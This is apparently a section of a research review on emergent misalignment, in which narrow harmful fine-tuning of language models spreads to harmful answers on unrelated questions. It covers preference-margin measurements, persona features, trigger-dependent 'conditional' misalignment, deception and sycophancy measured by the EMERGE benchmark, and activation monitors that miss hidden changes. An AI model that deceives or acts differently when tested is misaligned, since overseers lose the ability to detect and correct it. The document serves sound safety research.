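The most useful measurements here come from Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with about three billion weights, on each of Turner and colleagues' advice sets. They used LoRA and made about one pass through the data, which took 397 weight updates for the medical model and 337 for each of the others. They computed the training loss only on the reply tokens.

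To measure the shift, they assembled 69 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned reply. For each reply, they calculated the average log-probability per token:

q(reply) = log-probability of the reply / number of tokens in the reply.

The preference margin S is q for the misaligned reply minus q for the aligned one. A negative margin means the model assigns the aligned reply a higher probability per token. The shift is the margin after fine-tuning minus the margin before, so it is positive if fine-tuning raised q for the misaligned reply relative to the aligned one. Fifty of the pairs were used for discovery (the search for the parts of the network involved), ten for validation, and the last nine for final tests.

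To measure behavior, they sampled eight replies to each of 168 prompts from outside the training domains, at temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff. They required a coherence score of at least 70, which is stricter than usual.

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift on 50 discovery pairs, nats per token | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Mean shift on 10 validation pairs, nats per token | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
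| Misaligned share of 1,344 sampled replies | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |

For every model, the shift favored the misaligned reply in at least 49 of the 50 discovery pairs and in nine of the ten validation pairs. Its size depended more on the choice of pairs than on the training data.

Over a reply of 100 tokens, 0.29 nats per token adds up to 29 nats, a factor of about four trillion. The discovery figures would give more than 40 nats. If misaligned replies had started at odds of one in a billion, a gain of 29 nats would make them 99.97% of all replies. The factor is still large for shorter replies. Over 60 tokens, about the average length of an answer in the medical data, it is 36 million.

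### Why the rate is not near 100%

The effect of a shift depends on where the model started. Haseeb and Tahir give the margins after fine-tuning for the nine test pairs, which average −0.009 nats per token for the medical model, 0.013 for the financial one and −0.022 for the sports one. If these pairs had shifted by about 0.29, like the validation pairs, the original model would have favored the aligned replies by about 0.3 nats per token, or 30 nats over 100 tokens. The 29-nat shift from fine-tuning would then have roughly cancelled that preference.

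This reconstruction combines figures from different prompts, and another measurement fits poorly with it. A fourth model, fine-tuned on good medical advice, had a margin of −0.151 on the ten validation pairs. If the original model's margin on those pairs was similar, the harmful fine-tunes would have ended at about +0.14 there, well above zero. The near-zero average may therefore be partly due to which nine prompts happened to be left for testing.

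For a gain of 29 nats to produce a final rate of 27%, the starting odds of a misaligned reply would have to be about one in ten trillion, which is too low to check by sampling. Masud and Parvez drew 800 replies from each of two small models before fine-tuning and found no misaligned ones, which suggests only that the rate was below about one in 270. If the true starting rate was one in a thousand, misaligned replies as a class gained only about six nats, and most of the 29 nats measured on the pairs did not carry over to behavior. There are several reasons to expect a loss of this kind.

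The margins on individual prompts varied widely around the averages, from −0.38 to +0.62 nats per token across the three models and nine test pairs. Over 100 tokens, that would be anything from 38 nats in favor of the aligned reply to 62 nats in favor of the misaligned one. If these margins alone determined the replies, each prompt would produce almost only aligned replies or almost only misaligned ones. The overall rate of misaligned replies would then be the share of prompts with a positive margin, which is four in nine for the medical model and three in nine for the others. The sampled rates on the same prompts were 39% for the medical model and 51% and 42% for the others. These are roughly the size predicted, but the order is wrong, because the medical model had the most prompts with a positive margin and the lowest rate.

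Some prompts also give a model little opportunity to answer harmfully. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had a language model rate prompts by how easily they allow a reply that is both coherent and misaligned. A question about a risky investment allows such a reply far more easily than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics. Prompts with higher ratings had higher misalignment rates after fine-tuning. When a prompt hardly allows such a reply, even a large shift may produce nothing that the judge would count as misaligned.

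The formula divides each reply's log-probability by that reply's own number of tokens, so the margin loses information about length. Suppose the misaligned reply has 60 tokens, the aligned one has 120, and both average −0.5 nats per token. The margin is zero, but the log-probabilities are −30 and −60, so the model is e³⁰ times as likely to write the shorter, misaligned reply. Multiplying a margin by 100 gives the true log-ratio only if both replies have 100 tokens.

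The medical model wrote both replies in every pair, and the researchers selected them by their scores and by hand. Because the misaligned replies were sampled from the fine-tuned model, they probably gained more probability than misaligned replies usually do. The aligned replies came from the same model, which should cancel part of this bias. The financial and sports models also shifted by similar amounts on text they had not written, so the medical model's tendency to favor its own phrasing cannot fully explain the shift.

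The most basic problem is that a pair contains only two replies, whereas the misaligned rate depends on the total probabilities of two enormous sets of replies. Suppose that after fine-tuning, every misaligned reply to a prompt is as probable as every aligned one, but there are three times as many aligned replies. The margin is zero for any pair, but the misaligned rate is 25%. Such imbalances grow with length. If the entropy of aligned replies is only 0.05 nats per token higher, then at 100 tokens there are about 150 (e⁵) times as many typical aligned replies as typical misaligned ones. Fine-tuning can also raise the probability of many aligned replies that aren't in the benchmark.

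Giordani's measurements show that we can learn little from the probability of a fixed text alone. He compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, using several collections of existing text. The average log-probability of a toxic reply rose from −235 to −165 nats, but that of a correct answer to a factual question also rose, from −77 to −34. The original model concentrates its probability on its own polished style, so text by anyone else is very improbable. Fine-tuning reduced that concentration. Haseeb and Tahir's margin removes much of this general effect by subtracting the aligned reply's gain in log-probability.

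On the nine test prompts, 18% to 24% of the sampled replies were too incoherent to count as misaligned. Of the coherent replies, 51% to 62% were misaligned.

Another experiment by Haseeb and Tahir gives a rough idea of how much a per-token shift affects the rate of misaligned replies in sampling. In each fine-tuned model, they identified five attention heads that contributed strongly to the misalignment. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. During sampling, they replaced these heads' outputs with those of the original model's heads. On the validation pairs, they switched the same heads off and measured the change in the margin.

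| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned rate, all heads as fine-tuned | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Misaligned rate, five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Change in the log-odds of a misaligned reply, nats | −0.8 | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| Change in the margin with the heads off, nats per token | −0.066 | −0.148 | −0.110 |

Multiplying the per-token shift by 100 tokens predicts a change of 7 to 15 nats, but the log-odds of a misaligned reply changed by only 0.8 to 2.0, which is what the shift would add up to over 12 to 16 tokens. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differed and replacing a head is not the same as switching it off. Pooling the prompts also understates the effect, since the rate barely changes on prompts that strongly favor one kind of reply. Even so, the intervention with the smallest effect on the margin also had the smallest effect on behavior,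 and multiplication overstated the change in all three models.

### Gradual or sudden

The rate of misaligned replies can appear to jump during training even if the model changes gradually. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned reply start at −10 and rise by one nat between successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The rate is 0.7% at the fifth checkpoint after the start, 12% at the eighth, 50% at the tenth and 88% at the twelfth. An evaluator with a few hundred samples would see few or no misaligned replies for several checkpoints, then a sudden rise.

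Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes in a model with the smallest possible LoRA adjustment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the financial advice. They found misalignment, and the direction in which the weights were moving turned abruptly around step 200. But the turn did not coincide with a rise in misaligned replies, and it did not recur when they repeated the training phases. Similar oscillations appeared whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

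Answer length confounded one of the researchers' results. After harmful fine-tuning, about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed enough to restore the model, which then resisted further harmful training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

Most other evidence favors a gradual process. In curves Evans showed for GPT-4o-style experiments, the rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the rate of insecure code. Zhang and colleagues compared misalignment with training loss, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the training replies. In most of their runs, misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the improvement in loss, with some fluctuations. They also varied the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of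 weight updates during training, and found none that let the model learn the financial data equally well with clearly less misalignment.

It is less clear whether log-probabilities move before sampled behavior does. Evans plotted both and saw a gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models very early in training, but described both curves as gradual and cautioned that the early gap might not be robust. In the invented example above, an evaluator who measured log-odds directly would have had ten checkpoints of warning, but there may be less warning with actual models.

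Nghiem and colleagues tested a related early warning by tracking activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes before its token scores, along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and harmlessness. In 24 harmful training runs with a checkpoint every ten steps, their monitor raised an alarm before the misaligned rate passed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. This result gives little reason to expect a long lead from log-probabilities, though they are a different measure from activations. Training loss was a much poorer monitor when applied across data sets. It missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints, understandably, since it measures how well a model has learned its training replies, whatever they contain.

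### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein studied the same question with far more models. They reproduced the original result in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on secure and insecure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. To exclude damage that any fine-tuning on code would do, they counted a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

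Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were misaligned in both training runs, which used different random seeds. Three others were misaligned in one run. Larger models tended to be affected more (correlation 0.67), and only models with more than 200 billion weights were misaligned in both runs.

In the affected runs, the models had usually learned to write insecure code before they became measurably misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no misalignment until step 8 of 40, after which misalignment rose sharply. By that step, it had already learned 93% of the coding task in one run and all of it in the other. Across seven affected runs, the last safe checkpoint had 93% of the final coding skill on average, and at least 90% in five of them. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give access to checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default.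 This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the coding skill.

Bad medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned, on average after 39% of the task had been learned, and no checkpoint kept 90% of the skill without being misaligned. This difference explains how Haseeb and Tahir could see high rates in a model with three billion weights. Bad medical advice directly teaches a disregard for people's safety, which the evaluation questions also test, while insecure code is less directly related to those questions.

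A checkpoint counts as "safe" in this work if 720 completions show no statistically significant difference, so a behavior that had risen from one in a billion to one in 10,000 would go undetected. There is some evidence that such hidden changes occur. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, although the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure-code counterpart. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar problem in DeepSeek-V3.1 models trained on insecure code mixed with harmless examples. These models looked aligned on the standard questions at every mixing ratio, but they gave misaligned answers when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) mentioned coding. They did so more often when their training data contained more insecure code.

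### Which training tokens carry the effect

Masud and Parvez measured whether fine-tuning raises the probability of every training token a little or of a few tokens a lot. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the bad medical advice, they calculated how much fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of each of 409,330 tokens in the training replies. The gains were very uneven. The 5% of tokens that gained most accounted for 32% of the total gain, and the top 10% accounted for half.

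Few of the top tokens were medical terms. More of them were words that make advice sound surer than it should, such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe" and "unnecessary". Rare words tend to gain more from fine-tuning regardless of their meaning, so the researchers also compared tokens to which the original model had assigned similar probabilities. Confident words still stood out in the Llama model, but hardly at all in a Qwen model.

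To test whether these tokens affect behavior, they fine-tuned two smaller models on the same text but excluded some tokens from the training objective. Though the models still read the excluded tokens as context, they did not learn to produce them.

| Training condition | Llama, 1 billion weights | Qwen, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.6% misaligned | 4.5% misaligned |
| Random 40% of tokens left out | 8.0% | 6.4% |
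| Top 40% of tokens by gain left out | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The drop is large, but leaving out the top 40% of tokens removes much more of what the model could learn than leaving out a random 40%. The Llama model trained without the top tokens was also worse at predicting held-out bad advice, with a perplexity of 12.5 instead of 6.3, or about 0.7 nats more loss per token. Most of the added loss was on the confident words and other high-gain tokens, and relatively little was on medical vocabulary. Masud and Parvez describe the work as preliminary, with one training run per condition and eight evaluation questions.

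These results suggest something between an even drift across all tokens and a single branch, because the gain is concentrated in about six tokens per reply. However, the ranking covers replies to medical questions in the training set, and the large gains may fall on quite different tokens in other answers, such as one about a philosophical thought.

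## Why the shift reaches questions outside the training data

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice mostly raises the probability of words that make medical answers sound overconfident. The training examples contain no questions about boredom or politics, but the model's answers on those subjects become harmful too. Some spillover is unsurprising because the model uses the same weights for every question. But small per-token changes add up to a harmful answer about politics only if they push toward harm about as consistently there as they do in medicine.

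One explanation is that training changes a single internal variable, such as the model's representation of what kind of person is speaking, which affects answers on every subject. Another is that models generalize in the ordinary way, most strongly to questions that resemble their training data. Some researchers also suspect that common ways of measuring misalignment make it look broader or more robust than it is.

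### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for such a variable in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and people can often interpret it by reading the passages that activate it most. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activation rose after harmful fine-tuning and kept the top 1,000. They tested each of these by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token.

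Adding any one of ten features to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models gave no misaligned replies in tests until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

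Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to represent many kinds of speaker during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Strengthening a reckless speaker raises the probability of all the bad medical answers at once, which reduces the training loss. The loss doesn't discourage the same change on other subjects, because the data contain no questions about them. In 2026, Soligo and colleagues argued that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes the argument, the broad solution is more stable, reaches a lower loss and has more influence on the kind of text used in pretraining.

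Two other findings suggest that the features exist before fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered single features in four open models and raised the rate of misalignment to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning. They infer that this training probably draws on something the model already represents, because a score carries much less information than an example reply.

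Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, argue that fine-tuning teaches a character, a lasting disposition that may or may not show in a given reply. They fine-tuned two open models on answers written in an evil character and compared them with models trained on incorrect advice. The evil-character models were far more misaligned and kept their scores on a test of general knowledge, while the incorrect-advice models lost accuracy and showed almost no misalignment. So general damage to a model's abilities is neither necessary nor sufficient for broad misalignment. The comparison is weaker evidence that fine-tuning teaches a character, because the evil answers contained the same malice that the misalignment test measured.

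### A test before and after fine-tuning

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the most direct test of a pre-existing variable. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical replies under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. Because the replies were the same, the difference in activations reflected which speaker the prompt described. Across four subjects, including code, these differences lay along similar directions. Their overlap was 0.51, where 1 means identical and random directions would score 0.0008.

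Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. The misaligned rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% when Nadaf removed the same number of random directions. Adding the persona directions to the original model at increasing strengths raised its misaligned rate from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

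However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The model gave no bad advice even on the subject it was trained on, so the intervention may have removed its ability to portray any bad character. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning, while the model wrote its replies, eliminated about a third of the misalignment. The persona directions therefore seem to matter more for learning the behavior than for producing it later, at least in this model.

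Comparisons between fine-tuned models suggest a shared cause as well. Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads in each of their medical, financial and sports models by how far each head moved the activations toward misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five in every model. Copying these heads' outputs from one model to another restored 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned replies. All three models were fine-tuned on advice, so the result might not extend to models fine-tuned on code.

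### How one variable can tilt every token

In its last step, a language model computes each token's score as a weighted sum of activations. Adding the same vector to those activations at every position therefore changes a given token's score by the same amount each time. Suppose a reckless-speaker vector raises the score of "completely" by 0.2 and lowers that of "usually" by 0.1. At temperature 1, the log-odds of "completely" against "usually" rise by 0.3 nats wherever both words could come next, whether the answer is about a drug, a loan or a ski slope. Over ten such choices, the log-odds of the reckless wording against the cautious one rise by 3 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 20.

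The effect of a persona feature is harder to trace than this because researchers usually find these features in the network's middle layers, and later layers can strengthen, weaken or redirect a change depending on the context. Changing a single feature can therefore shift many token probabilities in the same direction, but by different amounts on different questions.

The variable could also work by branching. In that case, the model would in effect settle on a careful or a reckless speaker before it starts writing, and fine-tuning would make the reckless one more likely. The total shift would then be the same for short and long replies.

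Steering experiments show that a push at every token can cause misalignment, but they don't show that fine-tuning works this way. Wang and colleagues note that many of the features they found encode properties shared across long stretches of a document. This is consistent with a sustained push, but also with an early choice that the model keeps track of as it writes. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to change the feature only at the opening tokens and, separately, only at the later ones.

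### How far the change spreads

The persona account leaves open how much of a change learned in one subject should reach another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues measured this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), using five open models and many training settings. They plotted the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject against the rate on another subject, with both converted to probits. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of subjects, the points fell close to a single line. Between medical advice and do-it-yourself advice, the line accounted for 97% of the variation.

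One hidden variable could produce such a line. Suppose that training raises a quantity s, and that a model answers a question unsafely once s passes that question's threshold. If the thresholds in a subject follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then

probit of the unsafe rate = (s − m) / σ.

Each subject's probit is linear in s, so plotting one subject's probit against another's also gives a straight line. With the training subject on the horizontal axis, the slope is the training subject's σ divided by the other subject's. The slope is lower if the other subject receives only part of the rise in s.

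The fit does not prove that a persona is responsible, because earlier researchers found similar lines for the accuracy of ordinary classifiers. The lines also predict new models' behavior imperfectly. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out of the fit and used the lines to predict its unsafe rates, the predictions typically accounted for about two thirds of the variation.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the size of the LoRA adjustment mostly moved models along the same line, so the behavior spread less only when the model learned less of its training task. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope between medical and do-it-yourself advice to 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained. If both lines predicted 16% unsafe do-it-yourself answers when 50% of medical answers were unsafe, then at 90% unsafe medical answers they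 would predict 30% for the lower slope and 42% for the higher one. The lower slope fits the idea of a shared variable in the middle of the network, since training the last layers cannot change what earlier layers compute.

### Closeness to the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that one can predict much of the spread from the original model alone. They took 822 user questions that allow a harmful answer, recorded the original model's activations at the end of each question, and measured how far these were from the average for the training questions. After fine-tuning, a judge scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 for evilness. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, so questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. For the original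 models' answers, the correlation was only −0.07.

The reported correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one question, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions at similar distances and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Many other layers showed the same pattern, however. For the three advice data sets, closer questions were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer harmfully. This was not true of insecure code, so open-endedness cannot be the whole explanation.

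The researchers also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code that output the same advice. The advice format produced more misalignment than the code format, and changing the format reduced the misaligned rate by 52.5% on average. A fall from 30% to 14%, for instance, is a change of about one nat in log-odds. Since the test questions also ask for advice or opinions, some of what looks like broad generalization may come from a shared format.

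A test question's distance from the training requests can help predict whether a change will reach it, but not whether the change will be harmful, because that depends on the training answers too. In the original experiments, the secure-code and insecure-code models learned from the same requests, so every test question was equally far from the training requests for both models, but only the insecure-code model became misaligned.

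Distance from the training data also failed to predict the answers to slightly altered questions. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions, which left the meaning largely intact. The average evilness of the answers still varied by 52 to 74 points between versions, depending on the model, and this variation had almost no correlation with distance from the training data. A direction in the activations, fitted to the fine-tuned model's evilness scores, did much better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. The activations therefore contain information that predicts the answers, but similarity to the training data captures only part of it.

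### Directions that fail to transfer

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful data sets developed nearly the same misalignment direction, which is the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied data, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.

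| Model | Data sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The directions matched when both data sets contained ordinary conversation and mostly differed when one contained code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised that rate to 15.3%.

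These results are strong evidence against a single direction that controls misalignment in every fine-tuned model, but weaker evidence against persona features in general. A direction calculated from average differences can mix persona with format and style, as Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge about their own. Wang and colleagues had already found that different data sets activate different combinations of persona features, with insecure code the most distinctive. Nadaf's persona directions, which came from identical text under different system prompts, did overlap between code and advice. The persona account is therefore compatible with the failed transfers, but it would predict very little if it allowed a new persona for every data set.

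Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with telling the original model to be evil in a system prompt. After fine-tuning on insecure code, evilness fell with distance in all four models. With the system prompt, evilness fell about as steeply in Olmo, fell weakly or hardly at all in two others, and rose in Gemma. So fine-tuning does not usually amount to putting the model in an evil role on every question.

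Su and colleagues distinguish between a character and its expression. They trained models on equal numbers of malicious answers to prompts with a trigger phrase and harmless answers to prompts without it. The models expressed the malicious trait strongly when the trigger was present and hardly at all otherwise. A learned disposition can evidently depend on context, so a model may have one even if its harmful answers become rarer as questions get further from the training data. To test the persona account properly, researchers would have to use the features to predict, before fine-tuning, which questions will get harmful answers, and these predictions would have to be more accurate than predictions based on distance from the training data.

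### How much comes from the measurements

Rao and colleagues concluded that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied, partly because answer length explained most of the rapid recovery in their experiments. Nadaf replies that length explains the models' apparent immunity but not the original effect, because the length mismatch was in the good answers Rao's team generated for the recovery phase, not in the data that cause misalignment. Rao and colleagues do not deny that the effect exists.

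Their finding is still a reason to check other evidence of quick recovery, such as Wang and colleagues' result that about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o. If good and bad examples differ in length or style, a model could learn that difference and stop giving the answers a judge would flag, while keeping much of the harmful disposition.

*Position* reports a more basic problem, which is that harmless aesthetic preferences and scatological answers produced misalignment rates similar to those in some experiments with harmful data. The rates are also uncertain because they depend on the judge and the scoring cutoff. For the same set of replies, the rate was 3.7% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 8.0% with GPT-5 mini, a difference of 0.8 nats in log-odds due to the judge alone. For a model trained on legal advice, the rate was 27% or 42% depending on whether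 a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned.

Matched controls answer much of this objection where the effects are large. For *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, researchers built a benchmark called EMERGE and fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained controls on good answers to the same questions, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. The models in *Position* trained for three passes through the data at ten times EMERGE's learning rate, which may have contributed to their higher rates of misalignment. Aesthetic preferences may not be a neutral control either, because their misalignment direction closely matched that of bad medical advice. But in that case, data without harmful content can produce the same kind of change, so harmful content cannot be the only cause.

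Nadaf's controls show that a general effect of fine-tuning is easy to mistake for misalignment. Fine-tuning on a mixture of bad data on four subjects raised the log-probability of fixed misaligned replies by 128 nats on average. A harmless mixture of the same size raised it by 115 nats, but only 1.0% of that model's own replies were misaligned, compared with 26.9% for the bad mixture. Aligned replies also became more probable in both cases. When their gains are subtracted, the bad mixture shifted the preference toward misaligned replies by only 6.3 nats more than the harmless one did. The two models' rates of misaligned replies differ by 3.6 nats in log-odds. Comparing 6.3 with 3.6 is rough because the measurements used different prompts, but most of the 128-nat increase evidently had nothing to do with harmful data.

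Nadaf found the reverse of the original experiments' pattern after fine-tuning the same model on insecure code and on the same code presented as educational material. The educational versions gave misaligned replies slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than the insecure-code versions (1.8% to 5.2%). Rates this low make it hard to draw conclusions about personas.

### One score, several behaviors

EMERGE measures eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and excludes questions on the training subject. Its results are a problem for explanations that rely on a single variable. If one variable controlled every behavior, models with the same overall misaligned rate would also have the same rate of each behavior. EMERGE compares 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misaligned rates on the eight standard questions.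 In 68% of the pairs, the two models' increases in at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20, where 1 is the largest increase possible.

Many of these pairs came from different original models, which could respond differently to the same variable. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. These also differed in their mix of behaviors, so a single variable is not enough to explain the differences even within one model. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features increased factual errors.

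The changes seem to share a large common component, because the rate on the eight standard questions correlated at 0.84 with the average increase across EMERGE's behaviors. But that rate can miss specific changes. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on one set of misaligned mathematics answers left the rate at zero, even though deception increased by 0.31. An evaluator who used only the standard questions would have concluded that the misalignment had not spread beyond mathematics.

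## Reinforcement learning and compression: changes at a few tokens

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the probability of some tokens far more than others, and reinforcement learning can be even more selective. When developers reward a model for correct answers to mathematics problems, most of its next-token distributions barely change. Replacing a few dozen tokens per reply can be enough to recover or erase the gain in accuracy. The average shift per token is then small because most of the individual shifts are close to zero.

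### How much of a reply changes

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model trained only to predict text, with two versions trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. One version was trained with SimpleRL, which constrains the updates fairly tightly. The other was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability at each update.

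To compare two next-token distributions, they used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. If M is the average of the old and new distributions, then

JS = ½ KL(old ‖ M) + ½ KL(new ‖ M).

Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69 nats, when they have no token in common. KL divergence, by contrast, can be infinite if a token has zero probability under one model but not the other. This would have happened often here, because the researchers applied top-p sampling with p = 0.7 before comparing the distributions.

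The trained models wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and the researchers computed the divergence at every position. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. At most of these positions the base model was already confident, so there was little room for change. The average divergence was highest at the start of a reply, fell in the middle and rose slightly towards the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual replies had isolated spikes throughout.

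Even at positions where the divergence was above 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example replies, changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 examples of another model's reasoning. The divergence was higher throughout the reply, though still highest near the start, and more of the promoted tokens had been improbable before. This may be partly because the examples were in another model's style, whereas reinforcement learning trains on text that the model writes itself. With the same amount of data and number of training steps, supervised fine-tuning also changed the weights 2.4 times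 as much as reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5-32B and 6.9 times as much in a smaller model.

The theory of exponential tilting gives a reason to expect sparse changes. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimum under a KL penalty satisfies

new probability of a token = old probability × (1 + c × V_after) / (1 + c × V_before), with c = e^(1/β) − 1,

where V is the old model's chance of finishing correctly, before and after it writes the token. A token that leaves this chance unchanged keeps its old probability. Suppose that the chance is 10%, that β is 0.2, and that two equally likely tokens would change the chance to 18% and 2%. Their probabilities become 87% and 13%. This can only be part of the explanation, since DAPO has no KL penalty.

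### Swapping tokens between the models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the changed positions cause the gain in accuracy. They had the base model write a solution and computed both models' next-token distributions at each step. Where the divergence exceeded a threshold, such as 0.03 nats, they drew the next token from the trained model instead. After a set number of swaps, the base model finished the solution alone. They also did the reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions.

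| Training method and test | Swaps that recover the gain | Accuracy | Swaps that erase the gain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9% of tokens) | 8.2% to over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% to under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
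| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% to under 4.5% |

The counts are averages per reply and leave out swaps in which both models drew the same token. Accuracy changed smoothly as the number of swaps grew. The gain therefore builds up over dozens or hundreds of choices, which are still a small share of the reply, and does not depend on a single branch token. Many of the swapped words would look interchangeable to a human reader, but the model continued differently after them.

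The swaps left small differences at all the other positions, and these could add up too. If the KL divergence at each of 1,000 untouched positions is at most 0.03 nats, the total could be as high as 30 nats. In the experiment, the gain in accuracy did not require these differences, but they might still affect other properties of a reply, such as its tone.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, ran a similar test with greedy decoding. In four pairs of base and trained models, training had changed the most probable token at only 1% to 4% of positions, where the base model's entropy was 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's at each of these positions reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. Greedy decoding guarantees this result, because the text is then identical to what the trained model would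 have written. Inserting random tokens from the base model's top 20 instead did not improve accuracy, but this is a weak control, since the trained model's choice was typically the base model's second choice and a random one would usually be much worse.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used a better control. They sampled solutions to 120 AIME problems from Qwen3-4B-Base and intervened only where the base model's most probable token differed from the trained model's. At these positions, they inserted the trained model's top token in one condition and the base model's top token in another. Since the trained model nearly always opens with "Alright", they also tested that word alone.

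| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, base model's own top token at later disagreements | 14.7% |
| Same opening, trained model's top token at later disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

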